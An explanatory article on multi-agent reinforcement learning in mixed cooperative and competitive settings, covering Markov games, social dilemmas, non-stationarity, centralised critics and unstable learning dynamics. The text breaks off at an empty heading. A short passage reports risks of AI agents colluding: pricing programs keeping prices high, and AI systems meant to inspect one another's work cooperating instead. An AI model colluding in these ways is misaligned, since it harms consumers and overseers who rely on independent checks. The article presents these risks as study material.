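# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in mixed cooperative and competitive settings, and the risks of learned interaction

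## What is a mixed cooperative and competitive setting?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is a program that observes, acts and receives numerical rewards. Typical applications are warehouse robots, automated traders and self-driving cars. In some settings the agents form a team with a single goal, while in others, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed cooperative and competitive setting, also called a mixed-motive setting, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two cars on the same road both need to avoid a collision, but each gains a little by getting ahead.

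Much of economic life mixes cooperation and competition. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), a collection of test environments for agents in such settings, lists supply chains, joint ventures, licensing deals and open-source coalitions as examples. It also notes that researchers have built fewer systematic tests for mixed settings than for team games and contests. Mixed settings are harder to analyse. A team game reduces to finding the best joint plan, and a two-sided contest reduces to finding the plan that does best against the worst possible opponent, but neither simplification works for a mixed setting.

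### One agent learning alone

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) introduces the basic vocabulary, which comes from the single-agent case, with a Mars rover that must bring samples back to base. The rover can drive straight down a steep slope, with equal chances of reaching the base (reward +10) and of falling and breaking (−10). It can also take a longer route with three legs. The first leg takes it to Site A with probability 0.9 (−1) and otherwise leaves it stuck among rocks (−3). The second leg, to Site B, succeeds with probability 0.8, with the same rewards for success and failure. The last leg always reaches the base and pays +10.

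The rover's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards over time, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. A γ of 0.95 can represent a 5% chance at each step that the battery dies, or a preference for early rewards. The *value* of a situation is the agent's expected return from that point if it follows a given policy.

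With γ at 0.95, site B is worth 10 and site A is worth 0.8 × (−1 + 0.95 × 10) + 0.2 × (−3) = 6.2. From the start, the long route is worth 0.9 × (−1 + 0.95 × 6.2) + 0.1 × (−3), or about 4.1, and the slope is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so the best policy takes the long route.

That sum needs the probabilities, and a learner does not have them. What it has is a *value estimate* for each action in each situation, which it corrects after every attempt. In Q-learning, a standard method, the correction is

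Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where s is the current situation, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next situation, a′ any action available there and α the size of the step. The bracket measures the gap between the old estimate and what has just happened. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but now and then it tries a random one, because otherwise it might never find out that a neglected route is better. Q-learning arrives at the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The guarantee also requires the odds on the slope to stay the same from one attempt to the next. Other learners break exactly this condition.

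### The Markov game

The standard model for several agents is the *Markov game*. Game theorists call it a stochastic game, and Shapley introduced it under that name in 1953. It has these parts:

- a set of n agents;
- a set of states S, each a full description of the environment at one moment;
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
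- for each agent i, a reward function rᵢ(s, a);
- a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ.

At each step all the agents act at once. Their joint action fixes a separate reward for each of them and the odds of the next state. The word "Markov" means that those odds depend only on the present state and joint action, whatever came before. Agent i tries to maximise its expected return,

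Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where π₁ to πₙ are the agents' policies. Agent i controls only πᵢ, but Jᵢ depends on all n of them, and most of the difficulties of the subject start there.

The definition reduces to the rover's problem if there is only one agent, and to a small table of payoffs that the agents play repeatedly if there is only one state. In many applications, each agent sees only part of the state and must act on its own observations. The same definition applies whatever kind of program is playing. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for language models and credits it to Littman (1994).

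A game's reward functions alone determine whether it is cooperative, competitive or mixed. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) defines a game as fully cooperative if r₁ = r₂ = … = rₙ, fully competitive if the rewards always sum to zero, and mixed-motive if the agents' rewards are neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed.

Albrecht and colleagues use a test environment throughout their book in which robots on a grid collect apples, some so heavy that two or more robots must lift them together. If every robot receives +1 whenever any apple is collected, the game is fully cooperative. If only the robots that lifted the apple receive a reward, the game is mixed, because the robots compete for the light apples but need one another for the heavy ones. The two versions have the same grid, actions and physics, and differ only in their rewards.

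*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that if two agents want the same prize but only one can win it, their goals are symmetric but not identical. Their goals are identical only if they win or lose together.

### Two small games

Two payoff tables show most of what can go wrong between two agents. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the agent choosing the column.

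**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are traditionally called the temptation (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma (*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, 2026).

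A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Played once, the prisoner's dilemma has exactly one. Against a cooperator, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. Against a defector, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. So each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. (Repeated play adds the possibility of retaliation, and with it other equilibria.)

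*Social welfare*, the sum of all agents' returns, is 2 at this equilibrium. It would be 6 if both agents cooperated and 5 if only one did. In a *social dilemma* like this one, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

**Stag hunt**

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too, and 0 otherwise. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, with total welfare 8, because a hunter who switched to hare would drop from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, with total welfare 6, because a hunter who switched to stag would drop from 3 to 0.

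A hunter's choice between stag and hare depends on how likely he thinks the other is to hunt stag. If that probability is p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p, which exceeds the certain 3 from hare only when p is above three quarters. At exactly three quarters a hunter is indifferent, so there is a third equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability three quarters and hare otherwise. Each then averages 3, the same as from hunting hare.

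Cooperation can fail in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt for different reasons. The prisoner's dilemma involves both greed (T > R, so an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator) and fear (P > S, so an agent loses by cooperating with a defector). The stag hunt involves only fear, and a third game, chicken, involves only greed. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026), following Macy and Flache (2002), uses a wider definition of social dilemma that admits three classes of game. The narrow definition excludes the stag hunt, which matters because the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma need different remedies. A promise to cooperate that both agents believe is enough to fix a stag hunt, but not a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that trusts the other's promise still gains by breaking its own.

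The *price of anarchy* measures how much worse outcomes can be when agents don't coordinate. It is the ratio of the total loss at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total loss. Albrecht and colleagues write the prisoner's dilemma in losses: 1 each if both cooperate, 3 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone cooperator, whose partner loses nothing. The total loss is 6 at the worst equilibrium and 2 at the best outcome, so the price of anarchy is 3. When payoffs are gains, the ratio is usually the best possible total welfare divided by the total welfare at the worst equilibrium. That gives 6/2 = 3 for the first table above and 8/6, or about 1.33, for the stag hunt.

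The measure depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes nobody's incentives, but it lowers the ratio from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. The ratio is most informative when zero has a natural meaning, as with hours spent in traffic.

### From equilibria to learners

An equilibrium is a property of policies, and its definition doesn't explain how agents would find one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that game theory defines a rational outcome, and reinforcement learning provides a procedure by which an agent could reach it through experience. That procedure depends on how the training is set up.

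In *independent learning*, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm, such as Q-learning, and treats the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this is exactly right while the other agents' policies are frozen but wrong once they are all learning, because each agent's environment then keeps changing (the problem of non-stationarity). The small games suggest which behaviours such agents tend to learn. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection earns more against every possible partner, so learning keeps favouring it, and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* notes that independent learning often does end in mutual defection unless someone alters the incentives. In the stag hunt, if both agents begin by choosing at random with even odds, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so their early experience favours the worse equilibrium.

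*Centralised training* uses every agent's observations and actions during learning, though each agent later acts only on its own observations. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave each agent two networks. The "actor" chooses actions from what that agent can observe. The "critic" estimates how good those actions are, using all the agents' actions as input. After training, the agents use only their actors. Because each agent has its own critic, the agents' rewards can differ or conflict, so the method can be used in mixed settings.

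Training with a centralised critic has two limits. First, somebody must control all the agents while they train, which is reasonable for one company's robots but much less so for rival firms' robots. Second, better information does not change what each agent is maximising, so an agent with a perfect critic still gets more reward by defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

*Self-play* trains an agent against current or past copies of itself. It suits two-player, purely competitive games, where an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. Cooperative and mixed games offer no such guarantee. They often have many incompatible equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, so an agent trained only with copies of itself may learn a convention that other agents do not share.

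### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is the failure of agents with the same goal to act in a way that achieves it. In one experiment, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Researchers had trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers built in the clash and used versions of GPT-3.5, which are now old, the figures don't indicate how often such clashes would occur on real roads. But the experiment shows that two agents, each competent by its own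 rules, can fail together when neither has a chance to tell the other which rules it follows.

*Conflict*, in a broad sense, is any outcome of a mixed-motive game in which some agent could be better off without any other being worse off. For example, an AI assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone has such an assistant, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody will keep, and all the diners would be better off with a single reservation each.

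The definition gives some odd results on the two tables. Mutual defection counts as conflict, as it should. One agent exploiting the other, with payoffs of 5 and 0, does not, because any change that helps the victim hurts the exploiter. Two hunters who both settle for hare are in conflict by this test, though neither has harmed the other and most people would probably call this miscoordination. Conflict and miscoordination are less distinct than their names suggest, and the paper allows that miscoordination can occur where interests overlap without being identical.

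*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that were meant to compete or to check one another, at the expense of a third party. For example, the pricing programs of two petrol stations may both learn to keep prices high, at drivers' expense. Hammond and colleagues add that the older legal idea of collusion, which involves secrecy and intent, fits simple pricing programs poorly because it is hard to ascribe intent to them.

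The paper predicts that miscoordination will become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. It does not predict the same for conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and may have worse results as the agents become more capable.

Whether a pattern of behaviour belongs on this list can depend on people who do not appear in the payoff table. Suppose the agents in the prisoner's dilemma above are two fishing boats on a private lake, and cooperating means taking a modest catch. If both cooperate, each earns 3, the fish stocks last, and the total of 6 is the best available. Now suppose the agents are the two petrol stations, with the same payoffs, and cooperating means keeping the price high. Compared with low prices, high prices cost drivers 5 in this example, of which 4 becomes extra profit for the stations and 1 is the loss from journeys no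 longer made. Counting drivers as well as stations, high prices yield 6 − 5 = 1, while the price war yields 2. Mutual defection, which is a failure on the lake, is therefore better for the public when the agents are petrol stations. The learning algorithms receive the same rewards in both cases, so their training does not distinguish the good outcome from the bad one.

The third party can also be someone who relies on one AI system to check another. Several proposals for making AI systems safe have one system look for faults in another's work, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these proposals depend on the two not cooperating. If the two were writing a program together, their readiness to accept each other's work might count as good teamwork, but when one is inspecting the other's work, that readiness harms whoever trusted the inspection.

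## Why is it harder to learn while other agents are learning?

Learning from experience works only if the future resembles the past. Other learning agents break this condition because their behavior changes as they learn, even when the physical environment stays the same. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only under this condition, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### How experience goes out of date

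In a Markov game, agent i controls only its own part of the joint action, so the odds it faces are an average over what the other agents might do:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that their policies produce those actions, and each sum runs over all combinations of those actions. The rules of the game, P and rᵢ, stay fixed, but Pᵢ and Rᵢ can change whenever another agent updates its policy. This is *non-stationarity*, also known as the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same. The effect is stronger when agents know less about one another's policies, according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026).

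In the stag hunt, stag is the better choice only while the partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time. Suppose an agent has learned with a partner that does so 90% of the time. Its average reward has been 3.6 for stag and 3 for hare, so it hunts stag. If the partner's rate then drops to 50%, the expected reward for stag falls to 2, but the agent's estimate is still 3.6.

How long the mistake lasts depends on the step size α. A single hunt has no next state, so the Q-learning correction reduces to Q ← Q + α(r − Q). With α at 0.1, the estimate for stag drops below 3 after about five more stag hunts, and with α at 0.01 it takes about 47. If α shrinks so that Q is the plain average of all payoffs so far, an agent that has already hunted stag 1,000 times needs more than 600 new stag hunts. The convergence guarantee requires α to shrink, because with a constant α, random variation in payoffs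 keeps moving the estimate. So the shrinking step size needed for convergence in a fixed environment also makes the agent slow to respond when its partner changes.

Once the agent switches to hunting hare, the partner's experience is out of date too. Without the guarantee, the two may still settle on stable strategies, or they may keep adapting to each other in cycles, which the next section covers.

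Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to estimate values. It trains the network on random samples from a buffer of past transitions, a method called *experience replay*. This stabilizes learning for a single agent, but Lowe and colleagues explain that the stored transitions reflect the policies that the other agents had at the time. In the stag hunt, the buffer's average payoff for stag therefore stays above 3 after the partner changes, as long as more than 62.5% of the stored stag hunts date from before the change.

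### Noisy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The program samples an action, observes the return R and moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction R ∇log π(a), which makes the action more likely in proportion to the return that followed. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the expected return, the direction of steepest improvement, but any single step may point in a different direction. With several agents, R depends on everyone's actions, so a good action may get a low return because another agent chose badly.

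Lowe and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives a case in which the probability that a single sample moves the agents in the right direction halves with each added agent. N agents each choose 0 or 1, and agent i chooses 1 with probability θᵢ, initially 0.5. Everyone receives 1 if all N choose 1, and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is θ₁θ₂…θ_N, and its slope in each θᵢ starts at 0.5^(N−1), so every agent should choose 1 more often. But a single sample yields a step in that direction only if all the agents choose 1, which has probability 0.5^N, or one in four for two agents, one in 1,024 for ten and about one in a million for twenty.

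The main text of the paper states the proposition for a different game, in which the agents earn the reward whenever their actions match, whether on 0 or on 1. The result fails for that game. Agreeing on 0 is as good as agreeing on 1, so the true gradient at the starting point is zero and no sample can point in its direction. The proof in the appendix uses the game described above. It also gives the slope as 0.5^N, which is half the correct value, but this does not affect the probability.

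In the corrected game, the remaining samples have zero reward, so they produce no step rather than a step in the wrong direction. The variance of the estimate falls as N grows, as Lowe and colleagues acknowledge, but its average falls faster, so the ratio of average to standard deviation drops from about 0.58 for two agents to 0.03 for ten. A reward for partial success would make the problem much milder.

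More sampling reduces the noise but requires more model calls. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are needed when language models answer together over several turns. If two models try four joint answers at every turn and continue from each one, a one-turn task takes 8 model calls and a four-turn task takes 680.

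### Centralised critics

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) ranks the responses to non-stationarity by sophistication. An agent can ignore the fact that others are learning, forget old experience, prepare for particular kinds of opponent, learn a model of the others, or reason about how the others model it. Centralised training is another option.

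An early example is MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), Lowe and colleagues' method with one centralised critic per agent. "Deterministic" means that the actor μᵢ turns an observation oᵢ into one action instead of a set of probabilities. Training repeats five steps:

1. Each agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise for exploration. The program stores all the observations x, actions, rewards and next observations x′ in a shared buffer.
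2. For each agent i, the program draws a batch of these records and computes a target, y = rᵢ + γ Q′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′_N). Each a′ⱼ is the action that a slowly updated copy of agent j's actor chooses at x′, and Q′ᵢ is a similar copy of the critic.
3. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) − y)².
4. It adjusts the actor in the direction ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ). The second factor measures how the critic's estimate changes with the agent's action, and the first how the action changes with the actor's parameters.
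5. It moves the slow copies 1% of the way towards the current networks.

Once the critic has every agent's action as an input, the probability of the next state no longer depends on anyone's policy. In the stag hunt, such a critic would learn the payoff table, which doesn't change as the agents learn.

To choose between stag and hare, though, the agent also needs the partner's current probability of hunting stag. In step 4, MADDPG takes the other agents' actions from the buffer. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) contrasts this with FACMAC, a later method that draws those actions from the current policies. If the buffer dates from when the partner hunted stag 90% of the time, the average value of stag will be 3.6 even with a perfect critic.

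MADDPG still did well in its first tests. In one task, a "speaker" agent saw the colour of the target landmark and had to signal it to a "listener", which could move but did not know the target. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time with MADDPG, 32.0% with DDPG (the same algorithm with independent learners) and 13.6% with the simplest policy gradient method. With the older methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. In a chase task, MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times.

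The advantage was smaller when agents had to spread out over several landmarks without colliding. With three agents, MADDPG cut collisions from 0.375 to 0.209 per episode. With six, it cut them only from 1.585 to 1.366, and the average distance to the landmarks was almost the same for both methods. Lowe and colleagues also list the growing size of the critic's input as a drawback.

Later theory undercut the usual explanation of why centralised critics help. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved that, for teams with a shared reward, centralised and decentralised critics give each actor the same gradient on average if the critics are accurate and use the agents' full histories. A decentralised critic has already averaged over what the teammates might do, while with a centralised critic that averaging happens over many policy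 updates.

A centralised critic therefore cannot by itself get a team out of a bad convention. Lyu and colleagues show this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first, they earn 11. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 30. When both start by choosing at random, the first action averages −6.3 for either agent, while the third averages 3.7 for one and 1.7 for the other. In 50 runs of each method, agents with centralised or decentralised critics settled on the third action, which earns 5 when both choose it. A single controller choosing both actions found the pair that earns 11.

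Lyu and colleagues also proved that a centralised critic's gradient is at least as noisy as a decentralised critic's. In another of their games, two agents make breakfast. The reward is 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for the other two combinations. If the agent that picks the liquid chooses at random, a decentralised critic always values cereal at the average, 1.5, but a centralised critic values it at 3 or 0 depending on the liquid. In practice, a centralised critic is easier to keep accurate, because a decentralised critic's average goes out of date whenever the teammate's policy changes. But centralisation also makes the policy updates noisier, so the better choice depends on the task.

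A centralised critic can also reduce noise if the program uses it differently. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies critics whose estimate serves as a baseline, which the program subtracts from the observed return to see whether an action did better than expected. A baseline that accounts for the teammates' histories cancels out the luck of having good or bad teammates. For a given way of estimating returns, noise falls if ρ > σ_V / (2σ_Q), where σ_V is the spread of the baseline across teammates' histories, σ_Q is the spread of the chosen action's value and ρ is the correlation between the two. In the paper's experiments, critics with this extra information matched or beat critics without it.

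Giving the critic the true state of the environment instead of the agents' histories can lead the actors to learn worse policies. In Amato's example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agents can listen before opening one. A critic that depends only on the tiger's true position assigns no benefit to listening, so the actors learn to open a door without listening first. Amato favours critics that use both the state and the histories, as do Lyu and colleagues.

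### Models of other agents and ensembles of policies

An agent without access to the others' policies can estimate them. In Lowe and colleagues' version, each agent trains a small network for every other agent, which predicts that other agent's actions from its observations, and uses the predictions in step 2. On the speaker and listener task, this worked as well as using the true policies, although the speaker's model of the listener was fairly inaccurate. The method still requires access to the others' observations and actions, and a model trained on past behaviour lags behind a partner that changes suddenly. A later section covers methods that also predict how the others will learn.

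Modelling partners also helps language models. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, added a network that keeps a running summary of the task. During training, the network also learns to predict hidden facts and the partners' actions, with the correct answers taken from records of finished episodes. Teams trained this way outperformed teams with an ordinary actor and critic in Minecraft, web search and tool use, with the largest gains on tasks with many turns. Removing the partner prediction made the results worse. The agents shared a single reward, so they had no reason to mislead one another.

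A related problem is that an agent can learn to exploit one opponent's habits and then fail when the opponent changes. To address this, Lowe and colleagues gave each agent an *ensemble* of K sub-policies and picked one at random for each episode, so that every agent trained against a mixture. In a deception task, an adversary with an ensemble held the goal for 5.55 frames on average against single-policy agents, compared with 4.25 for a single-policy adversary. In keep-away, the figure rose only from 7.94 to 8.35. Each sub-policy learns from only its own share of the episodes, and nothing in the method forces the sub-policies to differ.

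### Corrected replay and different learning speeds

A program can reweight old data instead of discarding it. Amato describes a 2017 proposal by Foerster and colleagues to weight each stored record by the probability of the other agents' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability when the program stored the record. In the stag hunt, records in which the partner hunted stag get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and records in which it hunted hare get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average payoff for stag is then 2, which is correct.

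Reweighting old records requires knowing the other agents' old and new policies. The weights also multiply across agents, so with many partners a few records can dominate the estimate. And if the partner used to hunt stag every time, the buffer has no records of it hunting hare to reweight. A simpler alternative is to attach a "fingerprint", such as the episode number, to each record so that the value network can learn how payoffs have changed over time, though it must then extrapolate to the present.

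Another approach is to have agents learn at different speeds. If one agent's policy changes slowly, a faster learner faces an almost fixed environment and can adapt to it. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions learning rules with several timescales as a recent proposal for teams that train without central information. In the extreme case, the agents take turns. One learns until it can do no better while the rest keep their policies fixed, then the next one learns. If a full round brings no improvement, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Amato also describes HATRPO and HAPPO, two methods in which agents update one after another. Their inventors proved that, for teams that observe the full state, performance never gets worse from one update to the next.

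Taking turns to learn is slow and needs someone to enforce the schedule, which rival firms may not accept. It can also lead to a poor equilibrium. If both hunters start with even odds of choosing stag or hare, the first to learn switches to hare. The second then learns to hunt hare too, and neither has any reason to switch back alone.

### Training against a population

A learner can also train with many partners instead of one, so that a change in any one partner has little effect. If ten partners each hunt stag 90% of the time and one drops to 50%, the average falls only to 86%, and stag is still the better choice. Self-play against past copies is a simple version of this, since past copies no longer change.

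McAlinden and colleagues' training follows this pattern. For each episode, the program draws some teammates from a set of fixed policies and fills the other places with learning agents. The fixed teammates add variety without adding non-stationarity, but the learning agents still have to adapt to changes in one another's behaviour. The test used different teammates from the same distribution, so it gives little evidence about partners of a new kind, which a later section discusses. Somebody also has to build the population, and a learner prepares only for the behaviour in it.

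### What researchers use now

MADDPG has largely fallen out of use, according to Amato, although centralised critics are common. Two of today's standard methods, MAPPO and IPPO, extend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one update. PPO takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and its objective does not reward pushing the ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a good action more than 20% more likely in one update brings no further gain. MAPPO adds a centralised critic. IPPO is independent learning, in which each agent's critic uses only that agent's observations, though developers often have the agents share one network. PPO trains on fresh data, and its small updates make each agent's environment change slowly. Both features probably help with non-stationarity, but the comparisons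 below do not test this separately.

Amato reports that the two methods usually perform about equally well on standard benchmarks. In the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), both did well in most scenarios, and IPPO beat MAPPO in three of them. QMIX, a third common method, combines the agents' separate value estimates into one team value. It often beat independent Q-learning in *TABX*, but it needs a shared reward, so it does not suit mixed settings. The robot football benchmark *R2D-RL* (2026) tests all three methods, and *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) uses IPPO as its main baseline.

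The clearest recent evidence for centralised critics comes from language models. Liu and colleagues compared a centralised critic, decentralised critics and MAGRPO, a method with no critic that Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. All three did about equally well on short writing tasks with frequent rewards. On coding tasks with rare rewards and long tasks in Minecraft, the centralised critic did best, MAGRPO needed many more samples, and the decentralised critics struggled to converge. Non-stationarity is a likely reason the decentralised critics struggled, since each had to estimate returns from one agent's history while the other agent's policy kept changing.

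Most of this evidence comes from teams with a shared reward. It also leaves open how well the methods scale. Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks*, still treat the number of agents and the length of tasks as critical problems. Researchers also use the same algorithms in mixed settings. For example, *EU-ETS under attack* (2026) uses IPPO and MAPPO to study how low carbon prices affect the power sector. Such a simulation can train every company with a shared critic, but independent learning is a more realistic model of real rivals.

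## Do agents that learn together settle down?

Agents that learn together may settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, but their learning may also cycle, diverge or become chaotic. A game may have several equilibria, and the agents may reach a bad one. Most theorems in this area address only whether learning converges, not which equilibrium it reaches or how good that equilibrium is.

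### The simplest unstable game

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let x be the first agent's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let y be the same for the second agent. The first agent's expected payoff is xy and the second's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where each agent shows heads with probability 1/2.

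Suppose both agents learn by gradient steps of size η, and ignore for now that x and y must stay between −1 and 1. The slope of xy in x is y, so the first agent adds ηy to x. The second agent gains by lowering xy, so it subtracts ηx from y:

x′ = x + ηy

y′ = y − ηx

Squaring and adding these gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η at 0.1, that is only half a percent per step, but the distance grows about 1.64 times in 100 steps and about 145 times in 1,000.

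Smaller steps slow the drift but do not stop it. With η at 0.01, 1,000 steps produce as much learning as 100 steps at 0.1, and the distance from the equilibrium grows by 5%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, x changes at rate y and y at rate −x, so the distance stays constant and the agents circle the equilibrium for ever. None of this is due to noise, since both agents know their gradients exactly.

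The order of the updates also matters. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) studied the same game because some image generators learn by competing against a second network. If the agents take turns, so that the second responds to x′ instead of x, play stays within fixed limits instead of spiralling outwards, but it still doesn't converge.

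### Why the average can converge when play does not

The second agent's update can be rearranged as x = (y − y′)/η. Over T steps, the intermediate values of y cancel, which leaves

average of x = (y₀ − y_T) / (ηT).

If y stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards 0, the equilibrium value. The average therefore converges when the agents take turns or circle in continuous time. With simultaneous steps, y_T grows exponentially, so the average eventually diverges too. After 1,000 steps at η = 0.1, the average is about 1.45 times as far from equilibrium as the starting point.

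For agents that take turns updating their strategies, *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that the error in their average strategies after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T in a wider class of games, provided that some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Such an average is useful for computing an equilibrium, but less useful to anyone who has to deal with the agents' actual behaviour, which may never resemble it.

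### Looking one step ahead

A small change to the update makes play itself converge. In the *extragradient* method, both agents take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then move from the original point using those gradients. In the xy game this gives

x′ = x + η(y − ηx)

y′ = y − η(x + ηy)

The new terms, −η²x and −η²y, pull both agents towards 0. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, so with η at 0.1 the distance falls to 61% of its initial value after 100 steps. *Optimistic* methods have a similar effect but need only one gradient per step. Each agent moves by twice its current gradient minus its previous one, which is equivalent to assuming that the gradient will change by the same amount again.

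The same contrast appears in a much larger class, the *harmonic games*. In matching pennies, one agent would always gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. Harmonic games generalize this balance: at every joint action, the gains and losses from all possible switches by single agents sum to zero, once each action has a suitable positive weight. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, studied agents that choose the mixture of actions that minimizes total past loss plus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. With optimistic or extragradient updates and a small constant step, the agents approach an equilibrium exponentially fast, under a mild condition on the game. The paper also proves that without these updates, the agents move away from equilibrium in harmonic games whose payoffs are sums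 of two-player interactions.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that agents learning together can behave unpredictably instead of following a predictable cycle. Their two agents learned rock-paper-scissors in continuous time. Each move's frequency grew in proportion to its current value and to how far the move's payoff exceeded the agent's average. A tie gave ε to one agent and −ε to the other, so the game was always zero-sum.

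With ε at 0, play followed regular loops around the equilibrium. With ε at 0.25, three of the five starting points in their table led to chaos, and with ε at 0.5, four did. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. In the most unstable case, the gap between two nearly identical paths doubled about every 11 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that nobody could tell in advance which kind a given starting point would lead to.

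The agents' average payoffs were still the same as at equilibrium, though payoffs varied more from round to round. When the tie payoffs no longer summed to zero, play drifted towards long runs of rock, then paper, then scissors, with each run longer than the last on average. For one pair of tie payoffs, the run lengths were irregular.

These agents never forgot anything. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2003) studies agents whose memories fade, as they do in Q-learning with a constant step size, and finds stable cycles and bursts of irregular behaviour as well as chaos.

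### What no learning rule can guarantee

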